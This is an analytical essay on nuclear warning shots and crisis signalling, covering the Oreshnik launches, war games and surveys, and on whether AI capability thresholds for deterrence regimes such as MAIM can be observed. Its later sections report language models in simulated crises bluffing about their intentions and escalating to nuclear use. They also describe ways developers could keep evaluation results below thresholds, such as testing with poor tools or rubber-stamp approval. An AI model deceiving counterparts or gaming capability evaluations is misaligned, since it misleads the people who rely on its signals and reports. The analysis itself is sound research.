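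American policy became more restrictive in 2025. Donald Trump, then president-elect, had told TIME in December 2024 that he strongly disagreed with firing missiles hundreds of miles into Russia. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that the Pentagon had been quietly blocking such strikes since the spring, under a review procedure devised by Elbridge Colby. Colby had earlier led the study of Israel's alleged alert. In October Trump declined to send Tomahawk cruise missiles, which can fly more than 1,500 kilometres, but in November Ukraine announced that it had again fired ATACMS into Russia. European policy became less restrictive. Friedrich Merz, Scholz's successor, said in May 2025 that Germany, Britain, France and the United States no longer limited the range of the weapons they gave Ukraine.

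If the Oreshnik launch had worked as a signal, it should have pushed Washington and the Europeans in the same direction, because Putin had threatened them all and the Europeans were within the missile's range. Washington's policy changed after Trump's election, and he had wanted a settlement with Russia long before the launch. The launch may have given him one more reason for caution, but his election and existing views are enough to explain the change.

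### The Oreshnik in 2026

Russia fired the missile at Ukraine again on the night of 8 January 2026, this time at the Lviv region, near the Polish border. Russia's Defence Ministry said it was responding to a Ukrainian drone attack on one of Putin's residences at the end of December. Ukraine denied that any such attack had taken place, and American newspapers reported that the CIA did not believe Ukraine had tried to hit the residence.

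In 2024 everyone agreed that American and British missiles had landed in Russia. In 2026 the other side did not accept that anyone had crossed a threshold, so it could not tell what it was supposed to stop. Some European officials looked for another explanation in the strike's location and timing. It landed close to Poland, two days after Britain and France signed a declaration of intent to station troops in Ukraine after a ceasefire, and could have been a warning against that deployment. Moscow had often objected to such a force but did not give this as the reason for the launch.

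The leaders of Britain, France and Germany called the strike escalatory and unacceptable, and an American diplomat at the United Nations called it a dangerous and inexplicable escalation. In Kyiv on 9 January, the British defence secretary announced £200 million to prepare British troops for the planned force. If the missile was a warning against that force, it had no visible effect on the British government, which was its most likely audience.

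Repetition also changes what a launch can reveal. The shot in the earlier warning example was persuasive because irresolute states seldom fired. Now suppose that the missile has entered regular production and that an irresolute state would fire it with probability 0.6, against 0.8 for a resolved one. The opponent's estimate that he faces a resolved state then rises from 0.15 only to

(0.8 × 0.15) / (0.8 × 0.15 + 0.6 × 0.85) ≈ 0.19,

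which is just below the 20 per cent needed to make that opponent stop. The figures are invented, but the direction is right. In November 2024 a government could reasonably wonder whether Russia was about to do something it had never done before. By January 2026 Russia had also announced that the missile was on duty in Belarus, and another conventional launch looked more like a use of the arsenal than a last step before nuclear war.

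The signal's meaning therefore changed. The missile still reminds Europeans that Russia can reach their cities within minutes, a standing threat much like the one Russia's other missiles already pose. But the launches no longer convey, as the first was meant to, that they are a response to a particular Western action and that worse would follow if the West repeated it.

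## How the opponent reads the signal and answers it

A limited act can change an opponent's decision only if he notices it and understands it as intended. In October 1962 the United States tried to make this easy for Soviet submarine crews near Cuba. It chose a harmless signal, wrote down what it meant and told Moscow in advance, but one Soviet captain still called for his nuclear torpedo.

### The submarine B-59

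On 23 October, Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, told the navy to signal Soviet submarines to surface and identify themselves. The navy set out the procedure the next day. Its ships would drop "four or five harmless explosive sound signals", and a submerged submarine that heard them should surface heading east. The signals were practice depth charges about the size of hand grenades. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, the State Department passed the procedure to other governments, including the Soviet Foreign Ministry. The submarine commanders said in interviews many years later that they had never received it.

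In a passage quoted by the National Security Archive, Robert Kennedy recalled that President Kennedy was most worried during the few minutes when McNamara explained the charges.

On 27 October American ships cornered the submarine B-59, which carried a torpedo with a nuclear warhead. In the best-known account, by an officer named Vadim Orlov, the submarine was still under water when Captain Valentin Savitsky took the explosions for the start of a war and ordered the crew to ready the torpedo. In another account, from the National Security Archive, he panicked in the conning tower after the submarine had surfaced. He called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking. He called the captain back and calmed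 him, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

If the second account is right, the depth charges did not cause the most dangerous moment, and the missing notice mattered less than people usually think. But in both versions, an exhausted captain mistook American signals for an attack. The evidence is what the men involved remembered in old age. The commanders tried to suppress the story for almost 40 years, and even Arkhipov's account in *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations* dates from 1997, 35 years after the event.

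The notice would have changed how a captain interpreted the explosions. Suppose he thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that war has begun, and that if it has, there is a 90 per cent chance he would hear explosions around him. If he knows about the signalling procedure, he might expect a 50 per cent chance of hearing them in peacetime, so hearing them raises his estimate that war has begun only to about 17 per cent. If he has never heard of the procedure, he might put the peacetime chance at 2 per cent, and the same explosions raise his estimate to 83 per cent.

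The Soviet ministry had the explanation, but the crews who heard the explosions did not. A nuclear warning shot could go wrong in the same way. A president may get a message saying that the strike is limited, as Washington got a notice before the Oreshnik launch, while his radar operators and field commanders see only the missile or the flash.

### Why receivers see what they expect

Robert Jervis gave the standard explanation of such mistakes in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). He argued that people fit new information into what they already believe. This is often sensible, because most evidence is ambiguous and nobody can rethink everything with each new report. But it means that two governments can watch the same act and each find its own opinion confirmed. Because senders know what they meant, they tend to assume that the other side knows it too. Kenneth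 Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, notes in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) that on Jervis's account such distortions can turn a harmless beginning into a spiral of hostility.

An opponent who already thinks the defender is weak will probably take a warning explosion over the sea as timidity, while one who already thinks the defender is bent on war may take it as the start of an attack. Neither has a reason to stop. The warning is most likely to work on an opponent who was unsure about the defender, but a government that is losing a war can't choose which kind of opponent it faces.

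Signalling theory's remedy is the costly signal. It is hard to tell from history whether receivers respond to the cost, because a real signal comes mixed with earlier and simultaneous signals and the circumstances of the crisis. Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, used an experiment to separate these factors and reported a gap between senders and receivers. A sacrifice that means a great deal to the sender may not mean as much to the receiver. A later paper, *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, describes research as mixed on whether costly signals work, and notes that policymakers who send them rarely explain them by the logic of sunk costs. If senders don't think in these terms, receivers probably don't always do so either.

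The result is a reason not to assume that receivers read signals as the theory predicts. No experiment can reproduce the stakes of a nuclear crisis, though, and higher stakes might make receivers more attentive or just more frightened. In the worked example of a warning shot, the opponent raised his estimate of the probability that the defender was resolved from 15 to 41 per cent because he knew how often each type of defender would fire. A real opponent doesn't have those figures and has to rely on what he already believed.

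### Four ways to answer a warning shot

An opponent who has seen the warning can stop, carry on, hit back without nuclear weapons, or fire a nuclear weapon of his own. The sender hopes the opponent will stop. If he carries on, the sender has to escalate or look like a bluffer. A non-nuclear reply can do serious damage while leaving the sender as the only state to have broken the nuclear taboo, but the sender may read it as fear. A nuclear reply shows that the opponent is not afraid, and invites another strike. Any of these responses is also a signal, which the sender may misread in turn.

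American officials have rehearsed how to answer such a signal. In 2016 the National Security Council twice played out a scenario in which Russia invades a Baltic state, NATO starts to win, and Russia fires one or two low-yield nuclear weapons at allied troops or at a base in Germany to stop the fighting. Fred Kaplan described the games in his book *The Bomb* and in a radio interview, KUNR's *The threat of nuclear war hangs over the Russia-Ukraine crisis* (2022).

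The first players were deputies, the second-ranking officials of the main departments. They began by discussing which weapons to use and on what targets. Then Colin Kahl, Vice President Biden's security adviser, argued that they were missing the point. According to The Insider's *Not waiting but preparing*, which summarises Kaplan's account, he reasoned that Russia would have become the first country to use a nuclear weapon since 1945, and that this was a rare chance to unite the world against it. A nuclear reply would waste that chance by making such weapons look normal, and it would not win the war any sooner. After hours of debate, the deputies, including the generals, agreed that at least the first response should be conventional.

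A month later their bosses played the same game. Someone made the same case, and Ashton Carter, the defence secretary, replied that America's alliances rested on the belief that the United States would answer a nuclear attack with nuclear weapons. Most of the others sided with him. They ruled out Kaliningrad as a target because it was Russian soil, and a strike there might lead Russia to strike the United States. They ruled out the Russian troops in the Baltic state because an attack would kill too many of the allied civilians they were meant to be saving. They settled on Belarus, which had no part in the scenario's war. Kaplan says the game ended there because nobody wanted to play what came next.

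The two groups gave opposite answers to the same question within a month, so a Russian planner could hardly have predicted the American reply. The only purpose of the Russian strike was to make the Americans stop fighting, but both groups chose to continue. The deputies saw the strike as a political blunder to exploit, and the principals saw it as a test of whether allies could trust American commitments. Nobody in either group seems to have concluded that Russia should get its way because it cared more about the Baltic state than the United States did.

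The choice of Belarus is less impressive as a signal. The principals reached it by ruling out everything more dangerous, much as a committee of allies might settle on an explosion over empty sea. Moscow could have inferred that Washington was willing to fire but afraid to hit Russia. Perkovich's (2020) review of Kaplan's book centres on the problem of planning a strike big enough to terrify the enemy but small enough for him to recognise as limited. A strike on a brigade in Belarus may be recognisably limited but not terrifying enough. Some players in a Washington think tank's game independently chose the same answer. A participant, writing for CISAC, a research centre at Stanford University, recalls that Russia used one tactical weapon in the game against American ships carrying marines to Latvia. The players who wanted a nuclear reply chose a Russian army brigade in Belarus because they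 thought a target in Russia was too escalatory.

In February 2020 Mark Esper, then defence secretary, played himself in a short exercise at the headquarters of US Strategic Command. In the scenario, Russia fired a low-yield weapon at a NATO site, and the stand-in president fired one back at a target in Russia. Officials did not disclose what happened next. The Cipher Brief's *The Latest US Nuclear War Game Gets Real* reports that, according to former participants, such exercises often end after the first exchange because no one can predict what follows or no one wants to.

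These games are decent evidence of how American officials argue when they receive a limited strike. Public accounts of them are second-hand, mostly from one journalist, and the games can't show how Russian leaders would take the American reply. The players also knew that nobody had died. Kaplan himself thinks the sight of a real mushroom cloud might persuade everyone to negotiate, or might convince them that they could not leave the strike unanswered.

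### What Washington threatened in 2022

In 2022 some of the same people faced the question for real. Biden was president, Antony Blinken, who had declined to take sides in the principals' game, was secretary of state, and Kahl had a senior post at the Pentagon. William Burns, then CIA director, later said there was a moment that autumn when he saw a genuine risk of Russia using tactical nuclear weapons, as quoted in the newsletter essay *We know you are contemplating the use of tactical nuclear weapons*. American officials planned for it. One of them told CNN that the fear was "not just hypothetical" and was based partly on information the government had picked up. Boing Boing's *U.S. planned rigorously for Russia using nukes on battlefield in Ukraine* (2024), which quotes the CNN report, advises some skepticism because the reporter had kept the story for a book.

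Biden did not publicly threaten a nuclear reply. As Public Seminar recounts, he wrote in the New York Times in mid-2022 that Russian nuclear use would bring "severe consequences", without specifying them. In September his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, raised this to "catastrophic consequences" and said that Washington had told Moscow privately, in more detail, what they would be. The journalist Bob Woodward reports that in October the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, warned his Russian counterpart by telephone that the United States would reconsider all the limits it had placed on its involvement in the war. Commentators outside the government talked about sinking Russia's Black Sea Fleet or destroying its army in Ukraine, but officials never confirmed either option.

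This was close to what the deputies had recommended in 2016, and to Scott Sagan's older advice to threaten a devastating conventional response. Moscow could believe the threat because the United States could have sunk a fleet without nuclear weapons. A threat to launch a nuclear strike on behalf of a country that was not an ally would have been harder to believe. The wording also left Biden free to choose something milder. But attacking Russian forces directly would have meant the war between NATO and Russia that he was determined to avoid. *Escalation Management in Ukraine* (2023) describes how the aim of avoiding that war conflicted with the aim of helping Ukraine defend itself, and how Washington worked out the limits as it went along, while Putin used uncertainty to deter NATO.

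Russia did not use a nuclear weapon, but because nobody tested the American threats, there is very little evidence about whether they worked. They may have helped, but so may the orderly Russian retreat from Kherson, the disapproval of other governments, or a decision in Moscow that there was nothing to gain. Putin may also never have seriously considered using one.

### Games that went past the first exchange

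Proud Prophet, played in June 1983 at Fort McNair in Washington, continued after the first exchange. It was an unusually serious game, with Weinberger and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff taking part behind the scenes. Over about two weeks, it tested the war plans and strategic ideas of the time, including limited nuclear strikes.

The political scientist Paul Bracken, who chronicled the game, wrote in *The Second Nuclear Age* that the Soviet team took Western limited strikes as an attack on its country and its honour, not as an invitation to stop, and answered with an enormous salvo. *Nuclear war games* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2024) quotes from another account, by William Langewiesche in the New York Times. In his account, both sides had taken care to spare the continental United States and European Russia, but Paris, London, Brussels and every major German and Polish city had been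 destroyed, and the dead already outnumbered those of the Second World War. Most of the fighting was still "tactical". The players had become genuinely angry, and neither side would consider surrender.

The anger is probably the most useful detail. Deterrence calculations include the losses a strike leads the victim to expect if he continues, but omit that the strike may also make him want to continue. These professionals reacted this way even though they were in a conference room and had lost nothing.

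Proud Prophet was a single game, however, and a different Soviet team might have stopped. Americans played the Soviet side, so their reading of the strikes was a guess at how Soviet leaders would have read them. According to War Room, the online journal of the US Army War College, the Pentagon has released the official report only with heavy redactions, and public knowledge rests mainly on Bracken's book, Langewiesche's article and an interview with Phillip Karber, who helped to create the game. The game shows that limited strikes can fail in this way, but not how often they would.

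The Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, has tried to do better by having many people play the same game. *Toward Improved Theories of Victory in Conflicts with Nuclear-Armed Adversaries* (Buchanan, Kearney and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. Before a workshop in February 2026, participants completed 106 runs on their own computers, each playing the United States while an AI played its opponents and allies. At the workshop they replayed the decisions with people in all the roles, including specialists as Russia, China and North Korea.

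In the scenario, Russia attacks a Baltic state, starts to lose, and uses four nuclear weapons against NATO, sinking a French aircraft carrier with one of them. Meanwhile, North Korea carries out a covert biological attack and then sets off a nuclear weapon as a demonstration. Half of the American players chose to escalate after the Russian strikes, though most of them preferred conventional weapons. Players representing allies tended to want a stronger response. The Japanese players expected the United States to use nuclear weapons on roughly the same scale as Russia.

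Many players wanted a reply that would "sober but not enrage" Russia. Buchanan and colleagues think that leaders in Moscow, Beijing and Pyongyang have the same idea about strikes on the United States, and may have misjudged how Americans would react. Each side hopes a measured strike will sober the other, but doesn't expect to respond that way itself.

In the runs where an AI played Russia, it mostly kept fighting at the same level and took the restrained American answer as a sign that Washington was afraid of nuclear war. The American decision to answer in Europe without nuclear weapons also encouraged more risk-taking in Asia. Both findings seem to support replying in kind, but the first is weaker evidence because the organisers had fed the AI mainly on their own workshop materials. It may have been repeating American strategists' views about how Russians think.

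The specialists who played Russia at the workshop were inclined to dismiss NATO's escalation as signalling unless it did damage on Russian soil or seriously hurt Russia in some other way. But they also said that the worst outcome for Russia was for NATO to keep fighting with conventional weapons, since this would steadily wear down the Russian army without the dramatic escalation that might split the alliance. These views are compatible, because a reply that looks weak to the opponent's leaders may still defeat their army.

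North Korea's explosion is the only demonstration shot in any of these games, and it did not go well. South Korea saw its survival at stake and held more tightly to its alliance. The American players' options ranged up to a large strike to destroy the North Korean arsenal or the regime, though most of them chose to carry on as before. The specialists warned that Pyongyang might expect a demonstration to give it political immunity. They may be right, but the biological attack came before the explosion, so the players' reactions to the two can't be separated.

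Buchanan and colleagues found no course of action that worked consistently better than the others. American escalation sometimes achieved its purpose and sometimes failed disastrously. Participants playing the same country rarely agreed on a choice by a clear majority, so a government planning a warning shot should expect a range of possible responses. The response may also come from a government that the sender was not addressing. Because of the French carrier, several participants feared that France would retaliate on its own and that Moscow would treat a French nuclear strike as an American one.

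### What surveys can add

Surveys reach a different group, the public of the country that would fire. Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco have surveyed Russians about nuclear strikes several times. In a 2021 experiment reported in *From Moscow With a Mushroom Cloud?* (2022), they gave a representative sample of Russian citizens randomly assigned versions of a story in which Russia is losing a war with NATO in the Baltics and considers a limited strike to avert defeat. Respondents were significantly more averse to nuclear strikes than to similar strikes with conventional missiles. They disapproved of a nuclear explosion in an unpopulated area about as much as of nuclear strikes in a more escalated version of the war.

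The Arms Control Association's *What the Russian Public Thinks About the Use of Nuclear Weapons* describes another of their surveys, on the war in Ukraine. Of those who answered, 36 per cent supported a demonstrative explosion over the Black Sea and 64 per cent opposed it, while 71 per cent opposed a nuclear strike on a military target in Ukraine. The war seems to have changed opinion little. The Peace Research Center Prague's *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too* summarises a follow-up experiment on nuclear use against NATO countries, in which opinion had stayed stable after the invasion despite official nuclear talk.

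If most Russians see hardly any difference between a harmless nuclear explosion and a strike, a demonstration would lose a Russian leader nearly as much support at home as a strike would. Planners tend to assume that a demonstration is a much smaller step. The loss of support should make a demonstration more informative, since a leader who was bluffing would have less reason to accept it. But the opponent would have to know about the disapproval and believe that it matters to a government that can jail its critics. The Russians surveyed may also have given a stranger the answer they thought safe, although the mood in wartime Russia would if anything have pushed them towards the hawkish answer.

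The surveys measure what Russians think of their own government using a nuclear weapon, not how people in the target country would react. Russians who disapprove in a survey might still rally behind their government after a nuclear weapon was used. Smetana and colleagues found evidence that British and American politicians attend to public opinion on nuclear use, but that evidence does not easily apply to Russian leaders. The research lacks an experiment in which officials in the target country learn of a demonstration or a strike and say what they think the sender will do next.

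### Crises played by language models

Payne's study comes closer to that, but with language models instead of officials. He had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. They played 21 games, for a total of 329 turns. Newer models are now more capable than all three.

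On each turn, a model first assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's next move. It then chose a signal, which was a public statement of what it intended, and an action, which did not have to match the signal. Both sides moved at the same time and saw each other's signal and action only afterwards. The models chose from 30 options, described in words without numbers, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. The options included a demonstrative explosion and, two steps above it, a single tactical strike on a military target.

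Payne recorded the models' signals and actions separately, and so could count the bluffs. GPT-5.2 did roughly what it had announced 75 per cent of the time, Claude 72 per cent and Gemini 50 per cent. Claude was reliable while the stakes were low, but at the middle levels of escalation, where nuclear signalling began, it went beyond its announced intention 70 per cent of the time. Its opponents could see a record of its recent behaviour but failed to adjust.

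The most striking misreading involved GPT-5.2, which had spent most of one game announcing stronger actions than it took. On what proved to be the last turn, Gemini noted this habit and forecast a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead chose a campaign of several nuclear strikes, which a random accident in the simulation then escalated into all-out war. In another game, Gemini wrote that the false alarms might be hiding a real strike, but still forecast only a threat. This is the kind of error Jervis described, since Gemini had the right information but interpreted it to fit its existing view of its opponent.

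At least one side carried out tactical nuclear strikes in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent). Full strategic war happened three times, once by choice and twice by accident. Limited use seldom made the opponent yield. Payne reports in his main text that the other side de-escalated 18 per cent of the time after a strike at or above the tactical level, but a table in his appendix gives 14 per cent (4 of 28 cases). Turns in the same game are not independent, but even if they were, a result from so few cases would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4 to 33 per cent. "De-escalate" meant only doing something less violent on the next turn. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

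Payne gives no separate success rate for demonstrations, but one exchange shows how a demonstration can backfire. Claude set off a demonstrative explosion, which Gemini interpreted as a calculated move to see whether it "would blink". Gemini answered with a direct nuclear threat against Claude's forces, one step up the escalation ladder, because it thought Claude would take anything less as a sign that the pressure was working.

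The rules explain part of this. On each turn, the side that had acted more violently gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a big enough lead won the game. A model that responded to a nuclear strike by stopping therefore lost territory immediately, with no settlement or face-saving formula to soften the loss. Twelve of the games also had a deadline, after which the side with more territory won. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A human or AI opponent has little reason to heed a warning if stopping means certain defeat. We would also need to know how often the models backed down after a conventional attack to tell whether nuclear use made them more likely to yield.

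Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who study nuclear crises through war games with human players, argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026) that such simulations yield data about language models, not about the people who would manage a nuclear crisis. The models learned strategy from Schelling, Kahn and their successors, who wrote much more about threats and resolve than about how to stop or accept defeat. They also learned from official statements, which exaggerate governments' willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence requires it. Payne agrees that the models may lack human fear, and he suggests checking them against human behaviour before relying on them.

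Payne cites a comparison by Max Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models playing a crisis between the United States and China were significantly more aggressive than national security experts. An earlier test of five models, Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts*, found that all of them escalated in some form, and that the most violent and erratic was the only one whose makers had not trained it on human feedback. Yet the AI that played Russia, China and North Korea in the Livermore runs rarely escalated. It mostly carried on as before, and became less likely to escalate as the game went on. Language models will evidently play aggressively or steadily depending on their instructions, reading material and rules, so Payne's 18 per cent is a poor guide to what a government would do after a real warning shot.

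## Whether AI capability thresholds can be defined and observed

A state that wanted to answer a rival's AI advances with a warning would need an AI capability threshold, which is a stated level of ability in an AI system, or of speed in AI progress, at which it will respond. The threshold would have to meet the same four conditions as a nuclear one: both sides know where it lies, the state can observe a crossing, it can attribute the crossing, and whoever crossed knows that the state saw. Seismometers around the world detect a nuclear explosion within minutes, and the country responsible knows that they have, but no instrument detects when an AI system becomes good enough at building other AI systems to alarm a rival power.

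Much of the debate concerns Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025. Under this regime, states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance through AI. AI companies have also set thresholds for themselves. In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, declared that it had met one of its own, and its competitor OpenAI proposed another for all the leading labs to share. Both cases help test whether thresholds can be defined and observed, because the people applying them had far better information than a foreign government would.

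### Candidate thresholds

The most direct threshold is a dangerous ability that a model shows in tests. The MAIM proposal names highly sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. A foreign government can test a company's released models but not its unreleased ones. In autumn 2026, Anthropic had three unreleased models whose training ended between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A government that tested only the public models would have measured what the company could do some months earlier.

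David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute adds two difficulties in *Refining MAIM* (2025). Developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. A model can also become much more capable after its main training through better tools and further tuning. It may therefore test below the threshold and cross it a month later, without any event that an outsider could notice. A developer that wanted its test results to stay below the threshold could test with poor tools.

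Computing power is easier to define than capability, because it is a number, and easier to observe. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) points out that the most advanced models need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. But from above, a data centre training a new model looks much like one answering customers' questions, and a developer can spread training over several sites.

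Computing power is also only loosely linked to ability. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model built with much less money and hardware than its American competitors. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold uses this example to argue that new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data may matter as much as chips but cannot be photographed. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and many of them far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model, and a foreign state that set its threshold there would have missed most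 of the Claude models released in 2026.

A third candidate is AI research that AI systems carry out without human approval. In 2024 an international group of scientists proposed a red line under which no AI system may improve itself or other systems without explicit human approval and assistance. After a workshop with 20 participants, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) tried to define more exact thresholds in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*. A lab crosses the first threshold when giving up AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. It crosses the second when AI agents could reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, for instance within a year, using less than 100 times the computing power of a leading training run and help from no more than a handful of people with generic technical skills. Catastrophic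 capabilities here are those that could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people.

The paper has authors from Fudan, Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Lab and American and Canadian institutions, so researchers in rival countries can evidently agree on what such a threshold means. Observing when a lab has crossed it is much harder. No lab will give up its AI agents or half its staff to find out whether it has passed the first threshold, so even its managers would be guessing. The indicators that Clymer and colleagues suggest, such as the share of code that agents write and what technical staff say about them, are all internal to the company. Approval is also easy to fake, since an engineer who approves whatever the system proposes technically complies with the rule. The paper describes its thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action", which seems right.

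The last candidate threshold is the speed of AI progress, which outsiders can estimate from public test scores. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* uses an index that combines many tests, and estimates that progress sped up by 90 per cent in April 2024. It links this to the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well. A state that had threatened to respond to a doubling of speed would have come close to acting in 2024, though the likely cause was a new way of training models and not AI taking over research. The threshold therefore has to specify a cause as well as a speed, and outsiders can seldom see the cause. A company can also hide an acceleration for a time by not releasing its best models.

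| Threshold | Do both sides know where it lies? | Can an outside state observe a crossing? | Can it attribute the crossing? | Does the crosser know the state saw it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous ability in tests | If they agree on the test | Only in released models | To a company | Only if the state says so |
| Computing power used in training | Yes | In part, from the size of data centres | To a company, usually | It can guess |
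| AI research without human approval | Roughly | Hardly, without spies or inspectors | To a company | No |
| Speed of progress | If they agree on the scale | Late, and without the cause | To a company | No |

Identifying which company built a model is easy. But a limited signalling response is meant for a government, and private companies lead AI development in the United States. China might hold the US government responsible for something that an American company had done without telling it.

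### The dispute over red lines

Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, compares AI with the first Soviet nuclear test in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive particles from that test in paper filters, but some senior people in Washington did not believe, or did not want to believe, that the American monopoly was over, and colleagues had to convince them with more intelligence. Rehman doubts that there will be comparable evidence when someone first deploys a superintelligence, an AI that surpasses humans in every intellectual field, and expects people to recognise it gradually. A government that needs months to convince itself will send its warning late, and the other side may already have taken its silence for acceptance.

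Abecassis thinks fully automated AI research is the latest threshold at which a state could still react. An earlier threshold would be vulnerable to what Schelling called salami tactics, because AI's help to researchers increases smoothly and no single step stands out. He also finds the MAIM proposal circular. The threat of sabotage is meant to give states the leverage to demand inspections, but a state cannot threaten to punish a rival for crossing a line if it needs those inspections to see the crossing. It would have to threaten something else, such as ordinary data centres or targets unrelated to AI.

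MIRI would rather set the threshold at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which spies and satellites could monitor fairly well. But this threshold would also stop a great deal of AI that nobody considers dangerous, so a rival would lose more by complying. Warnings are least likely to work on an opponent who would lose a lot by stopping.

Arnold worries that the United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service, mistake this for a dash to superintelligence, and sabotage it. Or it might watch the chips closely and miss a new model design. Progress may come in bursts too fast for analysts to follow, and a dozen or more American labs, many with several sites, are hard to monitor. A state that feared sabotage would also have good reason to spread false information about how far behind it was.

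Some invented figures show how quickly false alarms add up. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival crosses the line in a given year. Intelligence agencies would detect a real crossing 80 per cent of the time, but would also raise the alarm in 20 per cent of the years in which nothing had happened. When the alarm sounds, the probability of a real crossing is

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.31,

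so about seven alarms in ten are false. For a diplomatic protest this may be acceptable.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, his colleague at the Center for AI Safety, answered these critics in September 2025. They said that MAIM has a usable red line, which they call an intelligence recursion, in which a huge fleet of AI systems builds the next generation of AI fully autonomously. They wrote that, under most projections, such a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to disrupt it. If that timeline proves too optimistic, inspections could support earlier red lines.

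Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Laws also rely on vague words such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threshold such as "AGI", or artificial general intelligence, would mean too little to influence a rival, but they think governments could start with a loose line and clarify it in continuing talks. In the worst case, they say, the rival would learn from an early act of sabotage that it had crossed a line.

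This answers the complaint about vagueness well, but the complaint about monitoring less well. Everyone notices when a power grid fails, so the generals can leave their line vague and still know when someone has gone far beyond it. But a recursion inside a secure data centre might produce nothing visible for months. If a rival learns where the line was only from the first act of sabotage, that act has the same drawback as the French final warning, which reveals France's vital interests only after an opponent has attacked them. The rival may well believe that it did nothing wrong.

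Hendrycks and Khoja also reply that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. That is true, since governments might panic over bad intelligence even without a deterrence regime, but it doesn't make the threshold any easier to observe.

### Anthropic's threshold and METR's assessment

Several AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, have published safety policies that link precautions to levels of AI capability. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet that policy's threshold for automated research. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two would have before. AI, rather than extra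 staff or chips, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The policy would apply if Anthropic were to "observe or expect" this.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported publicly that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the private version of the report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic also conceded in the private version that the true factor might plausibly exceed two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, although most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking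 that they had not.

METR conducted this review as part of an 11-week investigation into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It saw test scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, headcounts and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 staff. It did not ask to try the unreleased models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said they would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, so a foreign state that counted chips would not have detected the speed-up.

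The estimate from test scores alone was 1.9, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If that interval is read as a spread of probabilities, there was a roughly 40 per cent chance that the true figure exceeded two. These figures also depend on the scale, because a test score can rank two models correctly without showing how far apart they are. Brinsa notes that other assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

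Informal staff polls did not settle the matter. Employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) had already objected that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

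Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made the work harder to check. He said in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. The concern is reasonable, but the redactions meant that METR could publish its conclusions and little of the evidence behind them.

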